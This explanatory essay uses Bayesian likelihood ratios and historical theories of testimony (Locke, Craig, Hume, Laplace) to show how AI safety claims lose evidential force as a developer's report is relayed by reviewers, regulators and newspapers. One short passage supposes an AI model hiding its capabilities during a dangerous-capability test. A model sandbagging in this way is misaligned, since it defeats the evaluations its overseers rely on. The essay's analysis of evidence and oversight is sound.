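# How evidential force degrades as safety claims pass through intermediaries

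## What does it mean for a report to carry evidence?

The evidential force of a report is how strongly it should move its recipient's beliefs. Philosophers of testimony and scholars of courtroom proof have long studied this idea, which applies to any claim that passes from one party to another. Safety claims about AI systems often pass through several. A company tests a model for a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and announces the result. Other organisations repeat, condense or examine the announcement, and most people learn of the claim only at the end of this chain, in a news story. An old idea, which John Locke made into a rule, holds that a claim grows weaker with every step from its origin. To judge whether that is right, we need to know how much force a report has to begin with.

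The chain starts with the developer, a company that trains AI models from scratch or significantly extends what an existing model can do (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). Developers commonly publish a system card with a new model, which reports its tests and safeguards. An outside reviewer is an organisation, other than the developer or a regulator, that examines a safety claim. A regulator is a public body with legal power to set and enforce requirements. Government testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are state-funded but act as reviewers when they test models before release, as both have done. The developer knows the most about its model and also has the most to gain from a good result. Reviewers may have less at stake, but according to Brundage and colleagues, most of them had only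 the access of an ordinary user as of December 2025.

Here is an invented case. A developer sets a danger threshold, a level of ability above which it would treat a model as dangerous, and tests a new model against it. The result is "below". Four texts follow, each of which relies on the one before:

- The developer's system card: "In this test the model scored below our threshold for helping a novice make a biological weapon. The test may understate what a persistent user could obtain."
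- The reviewer's published review: "The developer's testing places the model below the biological-weapons threshold."
- The regulator's summary of the review: "External review found the model below the threshold for dangerous capabilities."
- The newspaper's headline: "New AI model is safe, regulator finds."

Nobody here set out to deceive, and only the developer examined the model. The reviewer dropped two hedges, "in this test" and "may understate". The regulator then widened the claim from one ability to dangerous capabilities in general. The newspaper changed "below the threshold" to "safe", which is a different claim. The apparent source also changed, from the developer to an unnamed external review and then to the regulator. Sources are sometimes blurred in real documents too. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards sometimes mention outside evaluators only in the abstract,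 or leave out their names.

Readers also had less chance to ask questions as the claim was passed on, though comparing the four texts would not show this. The reviewer could have written to the developer to ask how many attempts the test allowed, but a newspaper reader has nobody to write to and would not know to ask the developer.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

To say how much force the original result had, one needs a measure. The usual one comes from Bayes' rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives in a form that uses odds. Let H be the claim that the model is below the threshold and E the test result "below". Then

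$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not-}H \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not-}H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not-}H)}$$

or, in words, posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. The prior odds are what a reader believed before the evidence came in, and the posterior odds are what the reader should believe afterwards. The likelihood ratio between them is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above one supports the claim, a ratio below one counts against it, and a ratio of exactly one leaves belief where it was.

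Suppose the test gives "below" with probability 0.90 if the model is below the threshold, and with probability 0.05 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.05 = 18. After a "below" result, a reader who began at even odds should move to odds of 18 to 1, which is a probability of 18/(18 + 1), or about 95%.

The 95% depends on that reader's initial estimate as well as on the test. A more suspicious reader, who gave the model only one chance in ten of being below the threshold, starts at odds of 1 to 9 and ends at 2 to 1, or about 67%. The evidence is equally strong for both readers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more extreme example, in which evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis from 0.001 to 0.35. The hypothesis is still more likely false than true, but the evidence for it is very strong, with a likelihood ratio of roughly 540.

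The 0.05 is the probability of seeing this evidence if the model is dangerous. Reading it as the probability that the model is dangerous, given the evidence, is a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. For a reader who starts at even odds, the mistake makes little difference because the correct probability is 1/19, or about 5%, but for the suspicious reader it is 33%.

A report's evidential force depends on how probable the report is if the claim is true relative to how probable it is if the claim is false, so neither probability is enough alone. When Barry George was tried in Britain for the murder of the journalist Jill Dando, jurors heard that the speck of firearm residue in his coat pocket was improbable if he had not fired the gun. They did not hear how probable it was if he had. An expert later put both probabilities at 1 in 100, so the ratio was one, and George won his appeal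 in 2007. Similarly, passing a safety test is weak evidence that a model is harmless if nearly all dangerous models pass too, even if harmless models pass reliably.

The expert in the George case also switched between different pairs of hypotheses without saying so, which, according to the encyclopedia, made the ratio meaningless. A likelihood ratio applies only to a particular pair of claims. A DNA match may be very strong evidence about who left a stain but much weaker evidence about who committed the crime. Similarly, the 18 applies to "below this threshold" versus "not below it". A model can be below one threshold and dangerous in some other respect, so a reader who applies the 18 to the headline's word "safe" is using a ratio that nobody has estimated.

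The two probabilities in the example are assumed. In practice, the 0.05 would be much harder to estimate, because a direct estimate requires models that really are above the threshold and a count of how often the test misses them. It also has a larger effect on the ratio. If the true figure were 0.10, the ratio would fall from 18 to 9, and the reader who started at even odds would end at 90%. Raising the 0.90 to 1 would only increase the ratio to 20.

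### What was said and what is so

So far the evidence has been the test result, but hardly anyone outside the developer sees it. Readers see a statement about it. "The developer said that the model is below the threshold" can be true while "the model is below the threshold" is false, because the test may have given the wrong answer or the developer may have misreported it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction for a drink-driving test, which has its own error rates, while the police officer may also lie about the reading. The 0.90 and the 0.05 cover only errors in the test. They carry over unchanged to the system card if the developer would have published the result faithfully whichever way it came out. If the developer would have published "below" regardless, the statement has a likelihood ratio of one, however good the test was.

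*How to Think about Historical Evidence about Anything, Part 1* (2016), following the evidence scholar David Schum, uses E for an event and E* for a witness's testimony that E happened. E* guarantees E only if the witness is perfectly credible. Legal reasoning from testimony therefore has stages, which *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* describes as a cascade. The fact finder first asks whether the reported event took place and then, if it did, how strongly it bears on the question at issue. In the running example, the event is a test run that ended in "below". A reader of the system card has to decide how far to believe that this event happened before the likelihood ratio of 18 is of any use. A reader of the newspaper has further stages to go through before that one. Such a chain has its own likelihood ratio, which cannot exceed 18 if nobody along the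 way adds evidence.

A reader therefore cannot simply adopt an expert's likelihood ratio. *The Influence of Validation Data* (2024) argues this for forensic science: an expert's opinion, even when stated as a likelihood ratio, is new information to which the recipient must assign their own likelihood ratio. NIST, the US standards institute, has publicised a related warning that an expert's ratio may distort the evidence for a jury. If a developer printed "likelihood ratio: 18" in a system card, a careful reader would ask how likely this developer would be to print that line about a model above the threshold.

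Philosophers disagree about how much an ordinary listener must reason about a speaker's reliability before believing what they say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* spells out the inference that a demanding view requires: this speaker is telling me that p; this speaker, or people like this speaker, have generally been reliable about such things; so the speaker is probably reliable now; so p. A more permissive view lets people believe what they hear unless something counts against it. The two views probably lead to similar conclusions about safety claims. The developer's commercial interest is a reason for caution on both views, and few readers could produce the track record needed for the demanding view's second premise.

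It can also be unclear who "the developer" is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* discusses a United Nations commission that published a report on population trends. Its members had divided the work, so before publication no single member believed, or had the evidence for, a claim that combined findings on North, Central and South America. The commission nonetheless seems to have testified to it. A system card that several teams wrote in parts may be similar, in which case "the developer said so" would be true even though no one person at the company could answer for the whole claim.

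### Relays and checks

An intermediary can relay a claim, passing it on without new evidence about the matter reported, or it can check the claim by examining the evidence for itself. The reviewer in the example relayed the claim, since it read the system card and repeated the result. If it had rerun the test or rescored the transcripts of the model's answers, it would have had a separate finding with its own likelihood ratio, and the public could have been better informed than it was by the system card alone.

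An example in *Argument Screens Off Authority* shows why a pure relay adds nothing to the report behind it. Whether it is night affects how likely a pavement is to be slippery, because it affects whether the sprinkler is running. Once somebody knows whether the sprinkler is running, the hour makes no further difference. Statisticians say that the sprinkler screens off the night. Likewise, the reviewer's sentence is useful only to someone who has not seen the system card. But if the reviewer would have left out any claim it found doubtful, its decision to repeat this one is a weak check on the claim.

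The name of the reviewing organisation does not establish whether it checked a claim or relayed it. Brundage and colleagues reserve the word "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true, but the audits they describe come in levels, and at the lower levels auditors rely more heavily on information from the company. The same review can check one claim and relay the next. The regulator's phrase "external review found" fits both cases, as would "confirmed".

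The confusion most harms readers who defer heavily to authorities. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's testimony replaces a reader's other reasons on a question rather than adding to them. Her critics think this permits far too much, and prefer to treat an authority's word as one strong reason among several. A reader who followed Zagzebski's view with the regulator's summary would set aside whatever they knew about the test's limits and accept the developer's own claim instead.

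### How sure a text sounds

Expressed certainty is how confident a text sounds. The headline in the example sounds the most confident of the four texts, though its writer had the least evidence. Forensic science has had the same gap between tone and evidence. *After Uniqueness* describes how courtroom experts, who long assumed that fingerprints and toolmarks have unique patterns, must now weigh probabilities instead of claiming certainty. Fingerprints are as strong as evidence as they were under the old practice, but experts have had to moderate their claims about them.

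A hedge can carry evidence, but an editor short of space will treat it as mere tone. The developer's clause "the test may understate what a persistent user could obtain" is a reason to think that the test misses dangerous models more often than the 0.05 figure implies. A reader who takes the clause seriously and raises the figure to 0.20 gets a likelihood ratio of 4.5, and goes from even odds to about 82%. A reader of the reviewer's version, which omits the clause, has no prompt to make that correction and stays at 95%, thirteen points higher.

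A confident claim can carry less evidence than a hedged one. If a developer would write "our model is safe" whatever its tests showed, that sentence has a likelihood ratio of one, so it is no evidence of safety. Suppose another developer reports its failures as readily as its passes, and writes "below the threshold in this test, which may understate the risk". Its statement has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 on the cautious reading and up to 18 on the generous one.

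## Does a report grow weaker with every step from its origin?

Locke argues in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* that "each remove weakens the force of the proof". He modeled this on the practice of English courts, which accepted an attested copy of a record as good proof but refused a copy of that copy, however credible the witnesses who vouched for it. Locke had never heard anyone object to this practice, and he extended it to testimony in general. A credible man who vouches for what he knows gives good proof. An equally credible man who repeats that testimony gives weaker proof, and a third who repeats it from the second gives weaker proof still.

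He was arguing against people who thought opinions gained force with age. A claim that a sensible person would have found improbable at the time could pass as beyond question a thousand years later, only because many people had repeated it.

Locke's rule has two parts. The first is that repetition cannot make a claim more probable than its first witness made it. This holds whenever nobody along the way adds evidence, so the invented newspaper headline could not have a likelihood ratio above 18, the ratio for the developer's test. The second is that every repetition makes the claim less probable. This needs a further reason, and Locke's was that passion, interest, carelessness and misunderstanding lead people to misquote each other. But some ways of passing on a report leave little room for such errors. A computer file copied without alteration, for example, is as good as the original. Locke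 also said that quotations deserve little credit "where the originals are wanting", and a reader who still has the original can correct the quotation.

The legal rule supports the idea of decay less than he supposed. It determines which documents a court will consider, and a court might sensibly refuse a second copy just because somebody could produce the first. Such a refusal is little evidence of how much worse the second copy is.

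### Craig's formula

Locke put no number on the loss. John Craig, a Scottish mathematician and clergyman, did so in a Latin treatise of 1699, which has since appeared in French. The formula of Craig, in *Principes mathématiques de théologie chrétienne* (2011), for a story that passes along a single line of witnesses is

$$P = x + (M-1)s + \frac{T^2}{t^2}k + \frac{D^2}{d^2}q$$

In the formula, x is what the original observer, whom Craig calls the historian, passes to the first witness, and M is the number of witnesses after that. T is the time since the event, measured in units of t, and D is the distance from it, measured in units of d. The letters s, k and q stand for the "suspicion" produced by one more witness, one unit of time and one unit of distance, respectively. Craig gave all three negative values, so each one lowers the result.

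Craig's P measures how much credibility a story still has, counted in eyewitnesses, as benarmus explains in *Forecasting the Second Coming*. It can be larger than one, so it is not a probability in the modern sense. Craig chose the rates of loss himself and said only that he thought they were not far from the truth. Each oral retelling subtracts a tenth of an eyewitness. Fifty years subtract a hundredth, and because the time term is squared, a hundred years subtract four hundredths.

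Craig calculated that the story of Christ would have lost all credibility around the year 800 if it had come from four historians, the evangelists, and been passed on only by word of mouth. He valued a written account at ten oral ones, so the four gospels began with the credibility of 40 eyewitnesses. In 1696 they still had that of 28, and they would reach zero in 3150. In Luke's gospel, Jesus asks whether the Son of Man will find faith on earth when he comes, and Craig inferred that Christ must return before that date, though probably not long before it. He meant this to correct people who expected the Second Coming soon.

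The arithmetic behind Craig's date bears on Locke's rule. Craig assumed that a manuscript lasts 200 years and that each recopying subtracts a hundredth of an eyewitness from its evidential force. About fifteen recopyings by 3150 would subtract about 0.15 of an eyewitness, and the time term accounts for nearly all the rest of the 40. In this calculation, the gospels lose credibility almost entirely because they are old, and a single manuscript that nobody had copied since the first century would lose about as much. Craig squared the time because he assumed that suspicion builds up like the speed of a body under a constant force, but he offered no evidence for that.

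The historian of statistics Stephen Stigler has read Craig's P more kindly, as an early version of the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which does let the evidence of separate witnesses add up as Craig wanted. Benarmus thinks the resemblance is mostly superficial, with good reason. A log-likelihood ratio of zero means no evidence, and a negative one means evidence against the claim. If the subtraction continued past 3150, the age of the gospels would become evidence that they were false. Craig avoided this by holding that the probability never wholly disappears, only its perceptible part, but he found the date by setting the whole formula to zero.

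### Hume's printers and copyists

In David Hume's psychological account, the *Treatise of Human Nature*, belief is a matter of how lively an idea is, and an idea gets its liveliness from something the believer now sees or remembers. Hume argues in *Of unphilosophical probability* that some of this liveliness is lost whenever the mind steps from one idea to the next, so a long argument convinces people less than a short one, even if every step is infallible. Unlike the loss Locke described, this one requires no errors. Hume listed it among the influences on belief that philosophers refuse to accept as legitimate, rather than presenting it as a rule of good reasoning.

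Hume saw that this was a problem for ancient history. A fact about Julius Caesar passed through many mouths before it reached the first historian, and every manuscript copy after that added a link. If belief fades at each link, then all belief in ancient history should have faded by now, or should do so eventually. Yet he thought it contrary to common sense that posterity could ever doubt Caesar's existence, as long as scholarship and printing continued as they were. He mentioned that others had built a "celebrated argument" against Christianity on the same ground, taking each link in the testimony to be no more than probable. He conceded that, on that supposition, every history must eventually lose all its force.

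He answered by first supposing that the historical evidence begins as "an entire proof". Very many links follow, but they are all of one kind and depend on the fidelity of printers and copyists. Each edition leads to the next in the same way, and "after we know one, we know all of them". The mind runs along such a series without stopping to weigh each step, so the belief stays lively. He believed that if the links had all been different and each had needed separate thought, no belief would have survived to the end.

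This plausibly explains why people go on believing in Caesar, but whether they are right to depends much more on how accurate the copyists are than on how alike they are. Twenty identical copyists who each have a one-in-ten chance of spoiling the text will probably spoil it, while twenty perfect copyists will preserve it however much they differ in other ways. Even very accurate copying is not enough if the chain is long. If each copy has one chance in 10,000 of corrupting the passage, the passage has a 99.8% chance of surviving twenty copies intact, but only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000.

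An argument close to Hume's does work, though he did not make it. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that printers as a trade reproduce texts faithfully, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the whole trade is corrupt. That reader should be 90% sure of the text after one edition and still 90% sure after a thousand, because the same doubt applies to every edition. The argument does not cover accidental slips. Scholars guard against those by comparing several surviving editions, which a single line of copies would not allow.

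Hume also leaves part of his own objection unanswered. Many people passed the report on by word of mouth before it reached the first historian, and careful printing cannot correct the errors they introduced.

If a thousand websites repost the developer's system card as the same file, they are links of Hume's kind, and the thousandth copy is as good as the first. But the reviewer, the regulator and the newspaper in the example each wrote a new sentence. A reader can't infer how faithfully headline writers report what regulators say from how faithfully reviewers paraphrase system cards, so these links need to be considered separately.

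### Laplace's twenty witnesses

Others calculated the loss by multiplying. In an anonymous paper of 1699, Hooper, Bishop of Bath and Wells, imagined a line of reporters whose reports each have five sixths of certainty. After two reporters, 25/36 of certainty remains, or about 69%. He rated reporters on integrity and ability, and ability included understanding what they heard and remembering it until they passed it on.

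The best-known version is by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902), supposes that an incident reaches us through twenty witnesses, each of whom had it from the one before, and that each testimony has a probability of 9/10. He multiplied:

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

This is less than one in eight, and the product falls below a half at the seventh witness. Laplace compared the effect to looking at an object through panes of glass, where a few panes are enough to hide what one shows clearly. He thought historians had neglected this effect, and that many events they took for certain would turn out to be doubtful at best.

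The multiplication is correct, but 0.12 is the probability that all twenty witnesses passed on the truth. A claim can be true even though somebody on the way got it wrong. To find the probability that the claim is true, one has to say what happens when a witness errs, and Laplace did so in a more technical work. In the example of Laplace, in *De la probabilité des témoignages*, somebody draws one ticket from an urn of n numbered tickets, and news of the number travels along a line of witnesses. Each witness repeats the number he heard with probability p. Otherwise he names one of the other n − 1 numbers at random. If y_r is the probability that the number is still right after r witnesses, then one more witness changes it to

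$$y_{r+1} = p\,y_r + \frac{(1-p)(1-y_r)}{n-1}$$

The part p y_r covers the case in which the number was right and the new witness repeats it. The rest covers a luckier case, in which the number had already gone wrong and the new witness, misreporting it, happens to name the ticket that was really drawn. When all the witnesses are equally reliable, the solution is

$$y_r = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\left(\frac{np-1}{n-1}\right)^r$$

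As the number of tickets grows without limit, this approaches the plain product, p^r, which is 0.12 for the twenty witnesses. With two tickets, it is ½ + ½(2p − 1)^r, which is 0.506 for the same twenty witnesses.

The two answers differ because errors can cancel when there are only two tickets. A witness who misreports "ticket 1" has to say "ticket 2", and if the next witness misreports that, the report is correct again. Two witnesses are both accurate with probability 0.81 and both wrong with probability 0.01, so the final number is right with probability 0.82. With twenty witnesses, cancelled errors contribute about 0.38 of the 0.506 probability that the number is right. With endlessly many tickets, a later error practically never restores the right number, so the number is right only if nobody erred.

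The twenty witnesses raise the probability of the reported ticket more when there are 1,000 tickets than when there are two, even though the final probability is lower. With 1,000 tickets it rises from 0.001 to 0.12, and with two it rises only from 0.5 to 0.506. In the table below, each witness is right nine times in ten, and all tickets are equally likely at the start.

| Tickets in the urn | Before any report | After one witness | After twenty witnesses | Likelihood ratio after twenty |
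|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 90% | 50.6% | 1.02 |
| 10 | 10% | 90% | 18.5% | 2.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 90% | 12.2% | 139 |

So the chain that ends at 12.2% carries strong evidence, and the chain that ends at 50.6% carries almost none. Laplace noted that as the line of witnesses grows, the probability falls towards 1/n, its value before any report. Long repetition of this kind removes a report's evidential force, but it doesn't make the claim less likely than it was before the report, even though the plain product falls towards zero. Laplace added that monuments and printing can slow the loss but never wholly prevent it.

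A verdict such as "below the threshold" is like the urn with two tickets, because it can only be mistaken for "not below". An exact score, such as 412 correct answers out of 1,000, is more like the urn with 1,000 tickets. If relays garbled reports at random, an exact score would still be useful evidence at the end of a long chain, while a verdict would be almost worthless.

### Witnesses with a favourite error

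Laplace assumed that witnesses distort a report at random, which they do not, and he knew this was his weakest assumption. A witness may mistake the ticket drawn for one that resembles it, and a dishonest witness may have a reason to name a particular ticket. Laplace thought it very difficult to include all such circumstances in a formula.

He did work through some simple cases in a later chapter of the *Essay*, *Concerning the Probabilities of Testimonies*. A witness who deceives one time in ten announces that number 79 has come out of an urn of 1,000. If he has no preference among false numbers, the probability that 79 was drawn is 9/10. If he has something to gain from 79, so that when he lies he names it one time in nine, the probability falls to 9/120, or 7.5%. In the table, a chain of twenty disinterested witnesses left 12.2% for the same urn, so one interested witness can weaken a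 report more than twenty disinterested ones in a row. We would miss this difference if we only counted steps, as Locke's rule suggests.

In another case from the same chapter, the urn holds 999 black balls and one white, and the same witness, with no stake in the matter, announces white. Drawing the white ball is exactly as improbable beforehand as drawing number 79, but the probability that the witness is right is now 9/1008, or just under 1%. It is so low because a liar who sees a black ball can only say "white", whereas a liar who sees a ticket other than 79 has 999 false numbers to choose from and will seldom pick 79. *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* (McGrew, 2025) makes the general point that an outcome that is improbable only because it is specific, like a winning number in a fair lottery, does not lower the credibility of a witness who reports it.

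A developer with a model to sell benefits from only one false report, that the model is "below the threshold." Readers cannot judge from the length of the chain how often such a developer would make that false report.

The phrase "reliable nine times in ten" is ambiguous. In the example of the urn with two tickets, Laplace's witness names the wrong ticket a tenth of the time. Another witness might forget what he heard a tenth of the time and guess. Half his guesses would be right, so he would be right 95% of the time. After a chain of twenty witnesses like him, the probability that the report is correct would be 0.56, compared with 0.506 for twenty of Laplace's.

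### Independence and known reliability

Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the links fail independently. If all twenty witnesses make no errors of their own but rely on one interpreter who is right nine times in ten, each is still 90% reliable, but they are all right or all wrong together. The probability that every link held is then 0.9. If failures were instead spread so that at least one link always failed, the probability would be zero. When we know only that each witness is 90% reliable, the probability could therefore lie anywhere between zero and 0.9, and Laplace's 0.12 is the value when failures are independent.

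The last assumption is that somebody knows how reliable each link is. *The Reliability of Witnesses and Testimony to the Miraculous* objects to giving each witness a single reliability factor, a practice that goes back to a formula of Condorcet's. Such a number leaves out most of what matters about the particular situation in which a person testifies, which is why late nineteenth-century thinkers such as John Venn gave up calculating with testimony. Long chains make the problem worse because small differences in reliability compound. Nobody can tell a 95% reliable newspaper from a 99% reliable one by reading it, yet twenty links at 0.95 give 0.36, while twenty at 0.99 give 0.82.

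Using an average reliability does not help either. Suppose a reader thinks the twenty witnesses are equally likely to be all 99% reliable or all 81% reliable. The average is 90%, as in Laplace's example. But the probability that every link held is the average of 0.82 and 0.01, which is about 0.42, more than three times Laplace's figure. The reader is mostly unsure what sort of witnesses these are, and as with the printers, that doubt does not multiply with every link.

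With real safety claims, it can be hard to say whether a link held, because the answer can depend on what the reader wants to know. The reviewer in the example reported the developer's result correctly but left out the warning that the test might understate the risk. That link held for a reader who only wants the test result, but failed for anyone who wants to know how far to trust the test.

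## How much evidence does each relay remove, and can repetition restore it?

Laplace's formula gives the probability that a report is still right after passing through a line of witnesses. To get the report's likelihood ratio, we need two such calculations, one for a model that really is below the danger threshold and one for a model that is not.

Two numbers describe a relay. Let t be the probability that it says "below" after hearing "below", and let f be the probability that it says "below" after hearing the opposite. A relay with a low t loses results, and a relay with a high f invents them. If a relay hears "below" with probability x, it says "below" with probability

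$$x' = tx + f(1-x) = f + (t-f)x$$

In the running example, x starts at 0.90 for a model below the threshold and at 0.05 for one that is not. A relay that errs one time in twenty in either direction has t = 0.95 and f = 0.05. It changes the 0.90 to 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.86, and the 0.05 to 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.095. The ratio falls from 18 to 0.86/0.095, or about 9.1. Putting the new figures back into the formula gives the result for each later relay in turn.

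| Relays after the test | Chance of hearing "below" if the model is below | Chance of hearing "below" if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.050 | 18 | 94.7% |
| 1 | 0.860 | 0.095 | 9.1 | 90.1% |
| 2 | 0.824 | 0.136 | 6.1 | 85.9% |
| 3 | 0.792 | 0.172 | 4.6 | 82.2% |
| 10 | 0.639 | 0.343 | 1.9 | 65.1% |

These relays are equally good, but each removes a different share of the ratio that reaches it. The first removes half, the second a third, and the third about a quarter. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks at a steady rate, because each relay multiplies it by t − f, here 0.9. Eventually the two probabilities are almost the same, and the report provides almost no evidence.

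The loss also depends on how strong the evidence was to begin with. The same relay that cuts a likelihood ratio of 18 to 9.1 would cut a ratio of 1,000 to about 17, and a ratio of 2 only to 1.9. (I keep the 0.90 fixed in all three cases and change only the chance of a false "below".) The legal scholar Peter Tillers drew attention to this effect, which he credits to Schum, in *My 1983 Comments on Circumstantial Evidence and "Inference-on-Inference"* (2010). He was criticising a theory popular with judges, that the strength of a chain of inferences is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Tillers measured the force of evidence by its likelihood ratio instead, which shows that a slight doubt about whether very strong evidence exists can destroy most of its value, an effect that multiplying the steps would never reveal.

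### The limit that a relay sets

Strong evidence loses so much force because a relay sometimes invents a "below", which sets a minimum on the chance of a false one. A relay with f = 0.05 will say "below" about a dangerous model at least one time in twenty, however good the test was. In *A defense of Columbo* (2010), the physicist Giulio D'Agostini worked this out for courtroom testimony. He showed that evidence in favour of a claim, once it comes through a witness, has a ratio no greater than the evidence's own ratio or t/f, whichever is smaller.

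In his example, one kind of box holds only white balls and the other holds one white ball and twelve black. Drawing a white ball has a likelihood ratio of 13 in favour of the all-white box. Suppose instead that a collaborator draws the ball, throws a die, and reports the wrong colour whenever the die shows a six. His report of "white" has a ratio of only 3.82. Because t/f is 5 for this collaborator, the ratio for his report could not exceed 5 however strong the evidence from the draw.

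For the relays in the table, t/f is 19, so the last relay in a chain caps the ratio for the whole chain at 19. After three relays, the report would have a ratio of only 6.4 even if the developer's test were perfect. The ratio with the actual test is 4.6, so improving the test would barely help people who read about it third-hand.

D'Agostini thinks that f/t for a human witness can hardly be less than about one in a million, and that in many practical settings one in a hundred or one in a thousand is already generous. Many weak findings reported by separate witnesses can therefore be stronger evidence than one very strong finding reported by a single witness. Without witnesses, ten independent findings with ratios of 10 each are as strong as one finding with a ratio of ten billion. If each witness has an f/t of one in a hundred, the single finding is worth at most 100 when a witness reports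 it. The ten findings, each reported by a different witness, keep a ratio of about 9 apiece and together come to around four billion.

### Omission and invention

Suppose a newspaper never invents a result, but prints only half of the "below" results it hears about, so that t = 0.5 and f = 0. Both probabilities halve, to 0.45 and 0.025, and the ratio stays at 18. Three such newspapers in a row would pass on only one "below" result in eight, but the ratio would still be 18. This is the clearest exception to Locke's rule, because each relay makes a report less likely to arrive but doesn't weaken it as evidence.

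A relay that never omits but invents one time in twenty (t = 1, f = 0.05) cuts the ratio to 9.3. The relay that did both cut it to 9.1, so invention caused almost all of the damage in the first step of the table. An editor who rounds an inconclusive result up to "below" is inventing in this sense. For a report of "not below", the effects of the two errors are reversed, and omitting true "below" results weakens the evidence.

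The omitting newspaper weakens the evidence for readers who see no report, but not for those who do. Without the newspaper, hearing that the test did not come out "below" is fairly strong evidence of danger, with a ratio of 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11. Silence from the newspaper is weaker evidence, with a ratio of 0.55/0.975, or about 0.56, because it may only mean that the editor had no room.

Under the data-processing inequality, a general result in information theory, a relay cannot on average increase the information a report provides about a claim. This holds for anyone who hears only from the relay, provided the relay's words depend on the truth only through what it heard. Information is measured in bits, and one bit would settle a question that started at even odds. The running example's test supplies 0.62 bits. Of these, 0.48 remain after one relay of the kind in the table, 0.38 after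 two and 0.30 after three. A relay keeps all 0.62 bits if it copies the report exactly or translates it into another language without losing anything.

The average in that statement includes cases where nothing is reported. The newspaper that prints half of the "below" results reduces the average from 0.62 bits to 0.21, even though every "below" it prints still has a ratio of 18.

A check is not bound by the inequality because it gives the intermediary a second source of evidence about the model. Suppose the reviewer reads the test transcripts for signs that the model was hiding what it could do. After a "below" result, it finds nothing suspicious with probability 0.9 if the model is below the threshold and 0.3 if it is not, a ratio of 3. If the reviewer publishes "below" only when the developer's test and its own reading agree, its report has a ratio of 0.81/0.015, or 54. Even this modest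 check triples the ratio of the developer's test, which a relay could at best preserve.

### Why the weakest link is a poor guide

A chain of relays can be weaker than its weakest link. In the table above, the weakest link has a ratio of 18, and the chain ends at 4.6. Some formal rules nevertheless come close to judging a chain by its weakest link. Under US evidence law, each statement in hearsay within hearsay must qualify for admission on its own. *Grading the Narrators* (2026), which adapts the Islamic tradition of grading those who passed on the sayings of the Prophet to claims that AI agents pass to each other, calls this a weakest-link principle. It may be a sensible test for what to admit, but it doesn't measure how much the admitted evidence is worth.

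Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) point out in *The problem of dependency* that the rule can also err in the other direction. Suppose a reader is 70% sure that the test came out "below". The reader thinks the model is 80% likely to be harmless if the result was "below" and 60% likely if it was not, perhaps because few models of that size are dangerous. The reader should then be 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 74% sure that the model is harmless, which is more than the 70% of the weakest step.

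The order of the links also affects the final ratio. Suppose an eager relay passes on every "below" and also turns one in ten contrary results into "below" (t = 1, f = 0.1), while a sparing relay never invents a "below" but omits one in ten (t = 0.9, f = 0). If the eager relay comes first, the two probabilities go from 0.90 and 0.05 to 0.91 and 0.145, and then to 0.819 and 0.1305, for a ratio of about 6.3. If the sparing relay comes first, they go to 0.81 and 0.045, and then to 0.829 and 0.1405, for a ratio of about 5.9.

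If the sparing relay comes last, it discards a tenth of the eager relay's inventions along with a tenth of everything else, but if it comes first, all those inventions reach the reader. The difference is small here but grows if the sparing relay is stricter. If it passes on only half of what it hears, the ratio is 6.3 when it comes last and 4.1 when it comes first. A press officer who exaggerates therefore does less damage if a strict editor handles the claim afterwards rather than beforehand.

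Phillips and Hahn (2025), in *Order Effects in Evidence Chains*, asked lay people what happens when two witnesses of different reliability swap places in a chain of hearsay. Only 24.59% picked the order with the greater evidential value. The other 75.41% made an error, including 49.18% who wrongly concluded that order has no effect. I think that answer is understandable, because order has no effect if each relay is as likely to turn "below" into "not below" as the reverse, even when one relay is much more accurate than the other. Order matters when the ratio of false additions to omissions differs between the relays, and calling a witness "80% reliable" leaves out that ratio.

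### Tests that never reach the first relay

The chain formula starts from the result that the developer released. D'Agostini's main complaint about public discussion of evidence is that people update on bare facts and forget to ask how they were obtained. This matters when a developer selects which results to release.

Suppose the developer runs five independent tests, each with the same 0.90 chance of reporting "below" if the model is below the threshold and 0.05 if it is not, and announces one "below" without mentioning the other four tests. A model that is below the threshold will almost certainly get at least one "below" in five attempts. A model that is not below it has a chance of 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 0.23, of doing so. The announcement therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 4.4 for a reader who knows how the developer works, and 18 for a reader who thinks there was only one test.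 With twenty tests, the ratio for the informed reader would be about 1.6.

If one test came out "below" and four did not, the developer's announcement of the "below" result is true. But the full record has a likelihood ratio of about 0.002, or about 450 to 1 against the claim. A reader who started at even odds and took the announcement at face value would be 95% confident that the model was below the threshold. Given all five results, the same reader would put the chance at about 0.2%.

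The newspaper that printed half of what it heard had only one result, which it either ran or didn't. The developer's ratio drops because it ran more tests, which gave a dangerous model more chances to produce a result the developer could announce. If the developer had run a single test, its "below" would also have a ratio of 18, even if it would have kept quiet about a failure. A later relay, however faithful, can't correct for this drop unless it knows how many tests there were.

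### Three reports of one test

In the chains so far, each relay relied only on the previous one, but news often spreads through several outlets that read the same document. Their reports then all depend on that document, so it is the source to assess.

Suppose three newspapers read the developer's system card, and each misreports its result one time in twenty, independently of the others. One report of "below" has a ratio of 9.1, as before. Two such reports together have a ratio of 17.1, and three have about 17.95. If the card gave the result as "below", all three newspapers will report that with probability 0.95³, or about 0.86. If it gave the opposite result, all three will misreport it with probability 0.05³, or about one in 8,000. So a reader who sees three matching reports can be almost certain what result the card gave.

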